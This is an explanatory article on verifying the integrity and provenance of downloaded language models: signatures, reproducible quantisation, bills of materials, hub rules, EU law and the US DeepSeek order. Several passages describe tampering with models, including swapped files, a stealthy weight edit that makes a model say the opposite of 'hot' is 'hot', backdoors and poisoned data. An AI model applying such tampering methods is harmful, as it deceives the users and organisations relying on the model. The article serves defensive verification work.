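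Companies that run models on many servers could check signatures automatically, but common software doesn't do this by default. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, from July 2026, examines KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers. KServe downloads a model from a hub or cloud storage and serves it without verifying it. If an attacker has replaced the file, customers get answers from the attacker's model.

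The study's author, a KServe contributor, proposed adding a signature check to the part of the program that downloads models. In strict mode, the server would refuse to start if the signature was wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashed. A missing signature has to count as a failure because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete the signature next to it. The proposal also includes a warning-only mode to help companies adopt the check gradually, but the study describes this mode as providing no protection.

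KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the study appeared. Companies can instead package a model as a container image, the format Kubernetes uses for software, and have existing tools verify the image's signature before it starts, though those tools need special configuration. They can also install an add-on that checks models after KServe has downloaded them. Neither check happens unless an administrator decides to set it up.

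### Checking very large models

Speed matters because people will switch off a check that delays their work. Hashing takes little time for most models but much longer for the largest ones. A company that adds servers at busy times may also download the same model many times a day.

The KServe study found that most of the delay is avoidable. Downloading 140 gigabytes took 2,220 seconds on the test machine. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, whereas hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read everything from the disk again. The test machine received only about 63 megabytes a second, so the processor could easily keep up. With a much faster connection and disk, it might not. The study did not measure how long it takes to check the signature, which does not depend on the model's size.

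A check during the download cannot detect changes made later to the stored copy. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. Their Sentry system hashes a model when it reaches the graphics processor, just before use. It can also check datasets.

Ordinary hashing works through a file from beginning to end, which makes poor use of a processor that can do thousands of calculations at once. Sentry can instead use a Merkle tree. It divides the model into blocks, hashes each block separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. If someone changes a block, only the hashes that depend on it need to be recalculated.

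For SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors compute slowly, Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as a CPU. For the more common SHA-256, which many processors have special circuits for, it was 1.1 to 30 times as fast in the main tests. The largest model in the tests had 1.6 billion weights, far fewer than in the models for which speed matters most.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by two Intel researchers, proposes a similar design for models of more than 100 gigabytes. They calculate that a graphics processor could in theory hash a terabyte in seconds, because it can read its own memory at up to 3 terabytes a second. But loading a terabyte into that memory would take about half a minute at the 32 gigabytes a second that the paper gives for the connection, and longer if the disk were slower.

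### From signed weights to the file people run

Faster checks don't help someone who runs a quantised model when only the original has a trustworthy signature. Liu and Tsai drew attention to the missing link between the original weights, which they call W, and the quantised file, which they call Q.

The most direct proof that Q came from W would be for somebody else to quantise W again and get exactly the same file. To do that, they would need:

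- the original weights;
- the recipe, which sets how many bits to use for each part of the model;
- any calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text;
- the tokenizer, chat template and other contents of the file;
- the environment, meaning the version of the quantising program, how it was compiled and the type of processor.

To measure how often this is possible, Liu and Tsai defined the Independent Verifiability Rate (IVR):

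$$\text{IVR} = \frac{\text{files a third party can rebuild bit for bit}}{\text{files examined}}$$

In August 2026, researchers selected the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no model weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. The researchers examined one file from each and searched all the model cards for further details.

| Information available | Repositories, out of 198 |
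|---|---|
| Original weights and any calibration file, including weights from the declared parent | 148 |
| The same, but only if the repository itself contains full-precision GGUF weights | 111 |
| Release of the quantising program | 19 |
| Compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting used to build that program | 0 |

None of the 198 GGUF files recorded everything the researchers required. This finding is mainly about record-keeping. GGUF has no standard field for the conversion environment, so a publisher would have to think to describe it on the model card. Some of the files might be easy to rebuild without that information. Liu and Tsai later rebuilt three of them by trying likely environments, but did not attempt most of the others.

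### What was missing

To find out which details mattered, the researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. All four belonged to one publisher, bartowski, who provides the original weights, the calibration file and the program's release number. Using only the information on the model cards, the researchers could rebuild one of the eight files.

The first missing detail was the exact recipe. Each card named a standard recipe, such as Q4_K_M, which stores most weights in about four bits, but for the three newer models the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision. The researchers could copy the full recipe from the header of each finished file. The second missing detail was an arithmetic setting in the quantising program, which affected the output on ARM processors, the type in recent Macs.

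Given both details, they rebuilt seven of the eight files exactly on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers. On an ARM processor, they rebuilt five. Two of the other three differed only in how they stored some blocks of zeros, which has no effect on the model.

The table shows the results for the Q4_K_M files on the x86 processor. A tensor is an array of weights, and a model contains hundreds of tensors. Granite was an additional test beyond the original eight files.

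| Model | Tensors matched using the card | Tensors matched with the exact recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 263 of 363 | 363 of 363 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 170 of 339 | No change, since the standard recipe was already right |

The Qwen2.5 file came from an older release of the quantising program, whose results also depend on the exact processor. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of compiler, processor and setting, and none reproduced the file. Files already in circulation may therefore remain impossible to verify even if publishers start keeping better records.

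Researchers tried to recreate a calibration file from the text its publisher had used. None of its 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by only about five parts in 100,000, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to share the calibration file itself and include its hash in the record.

The publisher in these tests discloses more than most, so the result of seven out of eight can't be generalised to the whole hub. It shows that exact rebuilding is practical for recent files when someone supplies the right information. For one other model, the researchers also reproduced the step before quantisation, the publisher's conversion of the laboratory's files to GGUF. An outsider could then trace the published file back to the laboratory's own weights.

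### Why two honest computers produce different files

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a calculation can depend on when they round. Suppose a calculator that keeps three significant digits computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after multiplying, 5.6088 becomes 5.61 and the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088.

Many processors can combine a multiplication and an addition in this way. Programmers call this floating-point contraction, and the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, decides whether to use it. The usual program for making GGUF files is llama.cpp. In the release that Liu and Tsai tested, its standard ARM version combined the steps and the x86 version did not.

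The difference affects the finished file because llama.cpp stores weights in small blocks, each with a scale that converts the block's short codes back into approximate weights. The program tries several scales and selects the one with the smallest error. When two are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it selects, and a different scale can change the codes for the whole block.

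With the standard settings, the two processors produced different files in three of the four quantised formats tested. Turning contraction off made all four match. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better, rose from 10.744 to 10.750 (0.06%), an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers measured this on only one model and one collection of text.

Other developers had already found the cause and the fix. One proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp turn contraction off whenever it quantises a model, but the project had not accepted the change by September. The same developer's tool, ggufpacker, saves the settings needed for an exact rebuild and publishes evidence that different machines get the same result.

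### Why a close match is not enough

A verifier who cannot reproduce a file exactly might accept small differences. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this would allow in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Changing the arithmetic setting altered 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Changing a weight's stored code by one step usually moved it about 20 times as far, so random tampering looked different from rounding.

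Even so, a verifier who did not know what kind of computer made the file could miss about two million of these random changes. A careful attacker could do more with fewer changes. The researchers altered the weights for a single word, each by too little to attract attention, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts tested. None of their statistical checks detected it, but an exact rebuild would have.

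One proposal is for quantisers to sign a list of everything they used, including the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file and the environment. Volunteers or companies could then rebuild the quantised file and post their results in a public log. Most users would only need to read the log, and one honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a false file. The proposal does not settle who would pay for this work across thousands of models.

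Rebuilding cannot detect a problem in the inputs, such as an attack already hidden in the original weights or a maliciously chosen calibration file.

### Checking a random sample

Rebuilding only part of a file would be cheaper. Suppose the file has $N$ blocks, an attacker has altered $m$ of them, and a verifier rebuilds $k$ blocks chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one altered block is

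$$P \geq 1 - e^{-km/N}$$

To make this 95%, the verifier needs

$$k \approx \frac{N}{m}\ln 20 \approx \frac{3N}{m}$$

If an attacker has altered 100 blocks out of a million, the verifier needs about 30,000 checks, or 3% of the file. With 10 altered blocks, it needs about 260,000, slightly fewer than the formula gives because it never checks the same block twice. With only one, it needs 950,000, which takes almost as long as rebuilding the whole file.

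Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread damage but bad at detecting a small, targeted change such as the one that made "hot" its own opposite. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks, so finding 100 altered ones could take 810,000 checks. Sampling also saves less work than the number of checks suggests, because the verifier would still have to download all 14 gigabytes of the original weights to confirm that they match the laboratory's ordinary hash. For these reasons, the researchers prefer a full rebuild wherever possible.

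### Evidence about training

Outsiders can repeat quantisation on a single computer, but can rarely afford to repeat a large model's training. So they need other evidence that the laboratory used the data and code it describes.

One option is attestation by secure hardware. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a record of which program ran and what data it received. A laboratory could use such records to show that an approved training program had processed a dataset with a particular hash, without publishing the dataset. Liu and Tsai suggest attestation for quantisation methods that cannot be repeated exactly, which may include those that run on graphics processors.

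Users would have to trust the hardware's maker and whoever approved the program. An attestation proves that the program ran, but the program could still contain mistakes or backdoors.

Secure hardware also has to cover graphics processors, since large models train mainly on them. Intel's current technology, TDX, isolates a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a larger one. The two Intel researchers describe an extension, TDX Connect, that would create a protected link to the graphics processors. In their 2025 paper, hashing on a graphics processor already works, but hardware attestation is a future feature. The two researchers also helped develop Atlas, a system that uses public logs and secure hardware to record every stage of a model's development, and they intend the faster hashing to work with it.

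Mathematical proofs of training would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but in 2025 the versions that keep the data secret still required too much computation for large models. For most models, the available evidence is the publisher's own statement, signed or unsigned. The OpenSSF format so far covers mainly file hashes, and its developers plan to add details such as training data sources later.

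Checking becomes more urgent when strangers contribute to the training itself. INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion weights, was trained partly on volunteers' machines, and its organisers checked the contributors' work with a method called TOPLOC. TOPLOC makes a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside a model as it produces an answer. According to Liu and Tsai, the fingerprint can reveal that someone used a different model, lower numerical precision or an altered prompt.

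An ordinary hash would not work here, because honest contributors use different hardware and rounding makes their results differ slightly. TOPLOC's fingerprints stay similar when the calculations are similar, so the organisers can accept small differences and use answers from strangers' computers as training material. The fingerprints do not prove that the organisers then trained the model correctly on those answers, so anyone who downloads the finished weights still has to trust that they did.

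## Bills of materials, agency guidance and hub rules

People can record what they know about a model even when nobody can prove how a laboratory trained it. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Software companies already exchange these lists so that they can look up which products contain a component that turns out to be faulty. Standards groups and governments have now extended the idea to models and datasets, mostly through voluntary standards and guidance.

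Companies mainly use two file formats for bills of materials: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. They tend to prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins, and CycloneDX for tracking security flaws. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group added models and datasets to SPDX. The group considered 103 fields and kept 36. It made only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields compulsory, choosing ones that real projects could probably fill in.

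### The G7 list

A file format determines how to write an entry, but customers also need to know which entries to expect. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*, written with the European Commission, on 12 May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group arranged the document's 50 fields in seven groups.

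| Group | Fields | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System | 9 | The whole AI system, its components and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, maker, design, training and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | The data used at any stage of a model's life |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the system |
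| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known flaws |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

A bill of materials doesn't have to come from the model's maker, so a company can write one for a model it downloaded. The agencies want the author to sign the bill and to state in it when a model's version or hash is unknown.

The general description of a model should include its parent model, abilities and limitations. The author can also list the parent as a separate component with its own hash and mark the model as derived from it. None of the model fields refers to a chat template or quantisation settings, though both can change what a model does.

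The agencies state that no field in their "minimum" list is mandatory and that the list creates no requirement, standard or law. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that a list with no compulsory fields cannot serve as a baseline. They also consider fields such as "security controls" too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They want software makers, customers and researchers to agree on a smaller set of fields that companies can provide now. Otherwise, they warn, companies may spend money collecting details that do little to reduce risk, or put off the work until the requirements are clearer.

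A shorter list for all software, including AI and open-source programs, followed in July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 other organisations, added each component's hash and licence to a 2021 list. It creates no new requirements either, but it advises organisations to ask their suppliers for SBOMs that meet it.

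### Filling in the fields for a community model

Suppose a company downloads HelpDesk-9B, a made-up model for customer support. A volunteer fine-tuned it from Google's Gemma 2 9B, and someone else quantised it and uploaded it as a GGUF file. The model card names the parent model and describes the fine-tuning data in one sentence, but doesn't link to it. The company fills in the G7 fields as follows.

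| Field | Entry | How far the company can trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | HelpDesk-9B | Verified on the hub |
| Model identifier | Repository address and exact revision | Verified on the hub |
| Model version | None given | Unknown |
| Model timestamp | Date of the last upload | Verified on the hub |
| Model producer | Google, the volunteer and the quantiser | Uploader's word, except for the quantiser's account name |
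| Model description | Support assistant fine-tuned from Gemma 2 9B | Uploader's word |
| Model hash value and hash algorithm | SHA-256 hash of the GGUF file | Verified by computing it |
| Model properties | Nine billion weights, stored in about four bits each | Verified from the file |
| Model input-output properties | Text in and out, tokenizer, context length | Verified from the file |
| Model training properties | Fine-tuned on example conversations | Uploader's word |
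| Model license | Apache 2.0 | Uploader's word, and doubtful given Gemma's terms |
| Model external references | Link to the model card | Verified that the link works |
| Dataset name, description and content | 40,000 English support chats, used for fine-tuning | Uploader's word |
| Dataset provenance | "Collected from public forums" | Uploader's word |
| Dataset identifier and hash | None given | Unknown |
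| Dataset statistical properties and sensitivity | None given | Unknown |
| Dataset dependency relationship and license | None given | Unknown |

The company can verify eight of the 23 entries. Another eight depend at least partly on the uploader's word, and seven are unknown. The eight verifiable entries all describe the file or its page on the hub and do not establish where the model came from. The company cannot verify anything about the dataset.

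The company could easily narrow some of the gaps. It could compare the weights with Gemma's to test the claim that the model was derived from Gemma. If the volunteer published the dataset, the company could hash it, inspect it and look for personal information. It would still have to rely on the volunteer's claim that the model was trained on that dataset and nothing else. The bill also needs entries for the data Google used to train Gemma, and the volunteer probably knows no more about that than the company does.

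### How much publishers write down

Published figures for documentation vary widely, mostly because researchers count different models. The first row of the table comes from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), the second from *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), the third from *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), and the last from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

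| Hugging Face models examined | Have a model card | State a licence | Name training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 most downloaded | 99.6% | 85% | Not reported |
| 97,940 with more than 100 downloads | Not reported | 73% | 39% |
| 1.92 million, with few exclusions | Not reported | Not reported | 7% |
| The whole hub, in an earlier count | Less than 40% | 8% | Not reported |

Popular models have better records, but a model card may still contain little information. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reviewed 500 cards by hand and found that nearly 68% gave no information about the training data and about 85% did not explain how the model was trained.

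Erfan and colleagues ran OWASP's free generator on each of the 97,940 models in their study to see how good a bill of materials it could produce from what publishers already provide. The generator collects information from the hub, writes a CycloneDX file and scores the file's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69.

Even a score of 54 overstates how informative the bills are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic entries that every bill had, such as the name of the file format and a serial number. Almost every bill also had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. About 17% of the bills listed technical limitations, and 10% included a safety assessment.

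The generator probably caused some of the gaps. Seven fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 bills, though many model cards discuss these subjects. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may have affected the results.

Many of the 269 top-scoring models were GGUF files, which seldom come with everything needed to rebuild them exactly. A model can therefore have one of the most complete bills of materials on the hub even though outsiders cannot confirm how it was made.

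Better software could fill in more of the fields. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that writes bills from a project's own code and data. Its developers tried it on eight projects and rated 91% of the 124 entries as good or perfect. It had trouble with fields such as the model's limitations, because the files often didn't contain the answers. Bills for ordinary software are often incomplete too. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) cites a study in which only 7% of software bills contained all the fields US guidance then required.

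### Whether an unverified list helps

The best argument for bills of materials is that they speed up recalls. Researchers had to search public code and model family trees to find who was using the small text classifier that Protect AI had flagged. A company with a bill for each product could search those bills for the classifier's name or hash in minutes. A hash matches only exact copies, so the search would miss fine-tuned versions unless the bills also named the parent model.

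A shared set of fields also lets customers compare suppliers and see what each has left blank. Friedman and Leiserson expect this to reward suppliers who know where their models and data come from. Even imperfect entries could help, because a supplier that has to ask where its model came from may find a problem before its customers do.

Critics reply that a neat bill of materials can make guesses look like facts. In SecurityWeek's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*, Nigel Douglas of Cloudsmith, a company that sells supply-chain software, says that documentation written afterwards "doesn't reconstruct origin". In the HelpDesk-9B example, a bill written by the company would only repeat what the model card claimed. Erfan and colleagues likewise warn users not to treat a bill's existence as evidence that it is complete.

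Supporters can answer that a signed bill at least identifies who made each claim. If a software vendor signs a bill that names the wrong parent model, its customers have a record they can use in a dispute. A signature from an anonymous account is much less useful to them.

A bill of materials would also be more useful if it showed how its author knows each entry is true. The G7 list allows for unknown values, but it has no standard way to distinguish a hash the author computed from a sentence copied from a model card. A third column like the one in the HelpDesk-9B table would reduce false confidence more directly than a signature would, and it would take little work to add.

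### Linking the records from training to answers

*AIBoMGen* (2026) points out that users of an ordinary bill of materials must trust the developer, and presents a system that creates and signs the bill during training.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of signed records. The first contains a combined hash of all the training documents. The second contains the hash of the finished weights and refers to the first. Further records cover quantisation and installation on a server, and the server then signs each answer it gives. A customer could trace an answer back through the chain to the training data.

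This would give customers of closed services a signed statement of which model produced a particular reply, which they now lack. A laboratory could also prove that one document was on its list without revealing the others. But the signatures cannot prove that the laboratory trained the model on the listed documents. The sample training record includes statements that all the data is licensed and that screening found no poisoned documents, but these would be the laboratory's own claims.

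Sharif suggests checking quantised files by measuring how far each layer's weights are from the originals and rejecting files with unusually large errors. This could miss a small, targeted change like the one that Liu and Tsai's statistical checks failed to detect.

Sharif, who works for a security company, submitted the proposal in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It was an individual draft, not an agreed standard, and was due to expire on 2 October.

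### Advice for people who download models

Buyers and developers also need to know what to do when the records are poor. The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States offer advice in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. TechInformed reports that they first published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026.

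Someone who downloads a model or dataset can follow much of the advice without the publisher's help:

- Keep outside data on an isolated machine until it has passed tests for malicious content and poisoning.
- Prefer reputable publishers, but treat everything from the web as untrusted.
- Choose file formats that cannot run code, and compare hashes or signatures.
- Test a model before using it, and repeat the tests later.
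- Keep a register of the exact versions that have passed.

The register is probably the most useful item for the effort it takes. It stops a program from silently loading a newer file under the same name, and the company can use it to find which models to retest when a better scanner becomes available.

The agencies also suggest training several models on different datasets and comparing their results, since a poisoned dataset might make one model stand out. They accept that this takes too much work for low-risk uses. Another suggestion is to prune a downloaded model (remove some of its weights) or fine-tune it, which can break up malware hidden in the weights but is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor.

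In other parts of the guidance, the agencies assume the model comes from a vendor. They tell organisations to investigate the vendor's security, require it to report incidents, write security duties into the contract and perhaps obtain the right to audit the vendor. They also list questions to ask, such as where the training data came from and how the organisation knows nobody tampered with it.

The company using HelpDesk-9B has no contract with the volunteer or the quantiser, and they may not answer its messages. But its own customers can ask it these questions and demand a bill of materials as a condition of buying. In practice, the last company in the chain has to do the checks it would otherwise have asked its suppliers to do, or tell its customers that it hasn't done them.

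### What hubs can do

Hubs can improve these records more easily than individual buyers, because they design the forms that publishers fill in. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that publishers usually described a dataset's contents and size, and suggested that the repositories' forms often encouraged this. Publishers usually left out information about confidentiality, and none provided an analysis of how their dataset might affect the people whose data it contained.

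Only 29.6% of the Hugging Face models counted in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* named a parent model. If the hub made this field compulsory, most publishers could fill it in in less than a minute. Some would not know the answer, so the form would have to accept "unknown" as well as "trained from scratch". The hub could check the answers by comparing model weights, but it should ask the publisher about any mismatch before imposing a penalty, because the comparison could lead to false accusations.

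Verifying publishers can put individuals at a disadvantage. Hugging Face gives badges to organisations whose identity it has confirmed, though Siddiq and colleagues stress that a badge does not mean anyone has audited the organisation's models. If companies accepted only models from organisations with a badge, the many unaffiliated individuals who publish models would lose users, however careful they were. Kaggle's prototype for automatic signing, by contrast, would treat hobbyists and large companies alike.

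Scanning requires no work from publishers unless it goes wrong. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file each time a publisher changes a repository and warns visitors if it finds an unsafe file. Cisco has announced that it will supply malware scanning for all the hub's public files. ModelScope had no documented scanning when Siddiq and colleagues compared the hubs.

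Hugging Face acknowledges on its *Third-party scanner* page that code inside model weights is not always malicious. A false warning is likely to hurt an unknown publisher more than a famous one, whose users may assume that the scanner is wrong. Hugging Face advises owners to remove a suspicious file, after which the repository appears safe again. An owner who follows this advice after a false warning removes a good file.

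A hub could also rank models higher if they use formats that cannot run code. Most publishers could convert their files easily, so they would lose little. The change would mainly disadvantage researchers with new designs, who often have to supply custom loading code and may have no large organisation to promote their work. Their models would at least remain available, which they would not under a ban.

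Rules on account names involve a smaller trade-off. According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Claiming inactive username*, the hub does not remove inactive accounts or give their names to other people. This protects people who still request models from an inactive publisher. It does not cover deleted accounts, whose names strangers could reuse, as SC Media reported. Permanently retiring deleted names would prevent this, but newcomers would have slightly fewer names to choose from, and a publisher who deleted an account by mistake would need a way to recover it.

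Removing a harmful model from one hub may only move it to another. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media reported that users were re-uploading some of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Civitai had identified each model by its SHA-256 hash, so hubs could share lists of these hashes and block exact copies, even renamed ones. Anyone could get around the block by changing one byte, but it would stop people who re-upload the same file. Hubs would also need a way for publishers to appeal, because one hub's mistake could otherwise remove a model from all of them.

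Removing a model from a hub does not help people who already have the file. Hugging Face's warning appears on the repository's page, which someone who has already downloaded the model has no reason to visit. A hub could email users who downloaded the model while logged in and alert the owners of models that list it as their parent. This would require keeping download records for longer, which some users would dislike, and would miss anyone who downloaded the model anonymously or from a copy elsewhere. A mistaken notice would harm a small publisher more than a mistaken label on a web page, so a person should confirm the problem before the hub sends any notices.

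## Legal duties and bans by origin

Hubs and buyers can adopt most of these measures voluntarily. A law can make them compulsory, but only if authorities can find someone to enforce it against. In the HelpDesk-9B example, regulators could easily reach Google, the hub and the company that sells the finished assistant. They might never learn who fine-tuned or quantised the model, and neither person earns money from it. The EU has dealt with this by giving each party duties based on what it does, while the United States has started to exclude models because of where they come from.

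### What the EU requires of model makers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train.

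The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source release | Open-source release with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
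| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and protection against theft or tampering | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use. The provider can keep the training data and code secret, so many open-weight models qualify. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that permit only research or require large users to negotiate separate terms. Some new Chinese licences require such negotiation, according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), so those models would probably not qualify.

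EU lawmakers waived the duty to give information to companies that build on an open model, reasoning that open releases are already transparent. That information includes the type and origin of the training data, which nobody can read from the weights.

The public summary fills part of this gap. The Commission's template requires a provider to name the large public datasets it used, describe its other sources and list the websites that supplied most of its scraped text. If researchers found poisoned data in a public dataset, they could look up which models might have been trained on it. The template does not require hashes, so they could not confirm which version of the dataset a provider had used.

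These duties began in August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common estimate of training operations is

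$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 8 trillion tokens, which gives $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and a threshold of $1.4 \times 10^{23}$. If the 40,000 chats used to fine-tune HelpDesk-9B averaged 1,000 tokens each, the volunteer needed about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or roughly 67,000 times too few to become a provider. Even above the threshold, the volunteer would have to document only the modification.

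This spares volunteers a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much harm a change can do. An attacker could rewrite a chat template, edit a few weights or fine-tune a model on poisoned examples with far less computing power than the threshold.

People who use the finished product may not know which model is inside it. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency tested Chinese base models and found that developers who built on them struggled to remove the Chinese government's official guidance of opinion. The agency's *Guided Intelligence* warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives through a chatbot without knowing its origin, and calls this a significant gap in transparency.

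### What the EU requires of products

The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must take care that third-party components, including those volunteers supply for free, do not make their products insecure. They must also keep a software bill of materials and report any flaw they find in a component to whoever maintains it. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to notify authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

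The Act fits programs better than models. It defines software as computer code, which clearly includes a loading script but perhaps not a file of weights. The bill of materials need only cover top-level components, so a company could list the quantised copy of HelpDesk-9B and leave out Gemma. A company that offers its assistant only through a website may fall outside the Act altogether.

An open-source steward, an organisation such as a foundation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use, has lighter duties under the Act. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help develop, but authorities cannot fine them. An individual cannot be a steward, and volunteers who publish without any commercial purpose have no duties under the Act. A hub does not become a seller merely by hosting their files.

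The EU's revised product liability directive follows the same pattern for products sold after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer even if the fault was in a free component, but not from the volunteer who made that component. This partly answers the question Siva Kumar and colleagues left open in 2019 about developers who unknowingly build on a tampered model. The directive protects individuals, so a business that loses money because of a faulty AI assistant would have to rely on its contract.

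### The order against DeepSeek

The US federal government has mostly acted through its own purchasing. Congress created a council in 2018 to review suppliers that might threaten national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council recommends exclusions, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides for civilian agencies, the defence department for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The first order, in 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence contracts.

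Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026, and the government published it on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

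Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue. If that period began when the order was signed, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. A supplier that first learned of the order in October may therefore have been too late to ask its agency to apply. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the secretary will review the order every year.

Most of the order's stated grounds concern DeepSeek's own online service and phone app. The service's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide powers to obtain companies' data, and it collects personal information from people who open accounts. Government employees might type sensitive material into it. The order also cites research that found critical flaws in the iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of these privacy concerns could apply to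 American models too.

Only one of the quoted grounds concerns the models themselves, which "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The same is true of any download. An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own isolated servers would avoid most of the other risks but would still have to remove the weights.

The defence and intelligence authorities issued their own orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that these two orders give no reasons and that the civilian order is broader because it covers products developed using DeepSeek implementations.

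### Finding DeepSeek inside a supplier's product

That broader wording makes compliance difficult for companies that sell to civilian agencies. Lawyers at the firm Wiley explain in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) that if a contract contains the relevant clause, the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used anything covered by the order, including through subcontractors. It must report anything it finds within three business days.

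Suppose a contractor runs a benefits office's chatbot, bought from a software vendor. The vendor built it on a model that a small start-up had fine-tuned from an anonymous Hugging Face account's file. The contractor can ask the vendor where the model came from, and the vendor can ask the start-up, but the start-up may have nobody to ask. Fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face have a listed parent model.

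The contractor could test the model's origin, but some of the most likely cases would be hard to detect. DeepSeek made several of its smaller models by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its larger R1 model. Comparing weights would correctly trace these smaller models to Meta or Alibaba but would not reveal DeepSeek's part.

The scope of "developed using" is also unclear. It plainly covers a fine-tuned copy of a DeepSeek model. It might also cover a model trained on a few thousand of DeepSeek's answers, or an ordinary program whose developers used DeepSeek to help write the code. Contractors had a similar problem with the Acronis order, which left them "to speculate what constitutes prohibited 'use'", according to The National Law Review.

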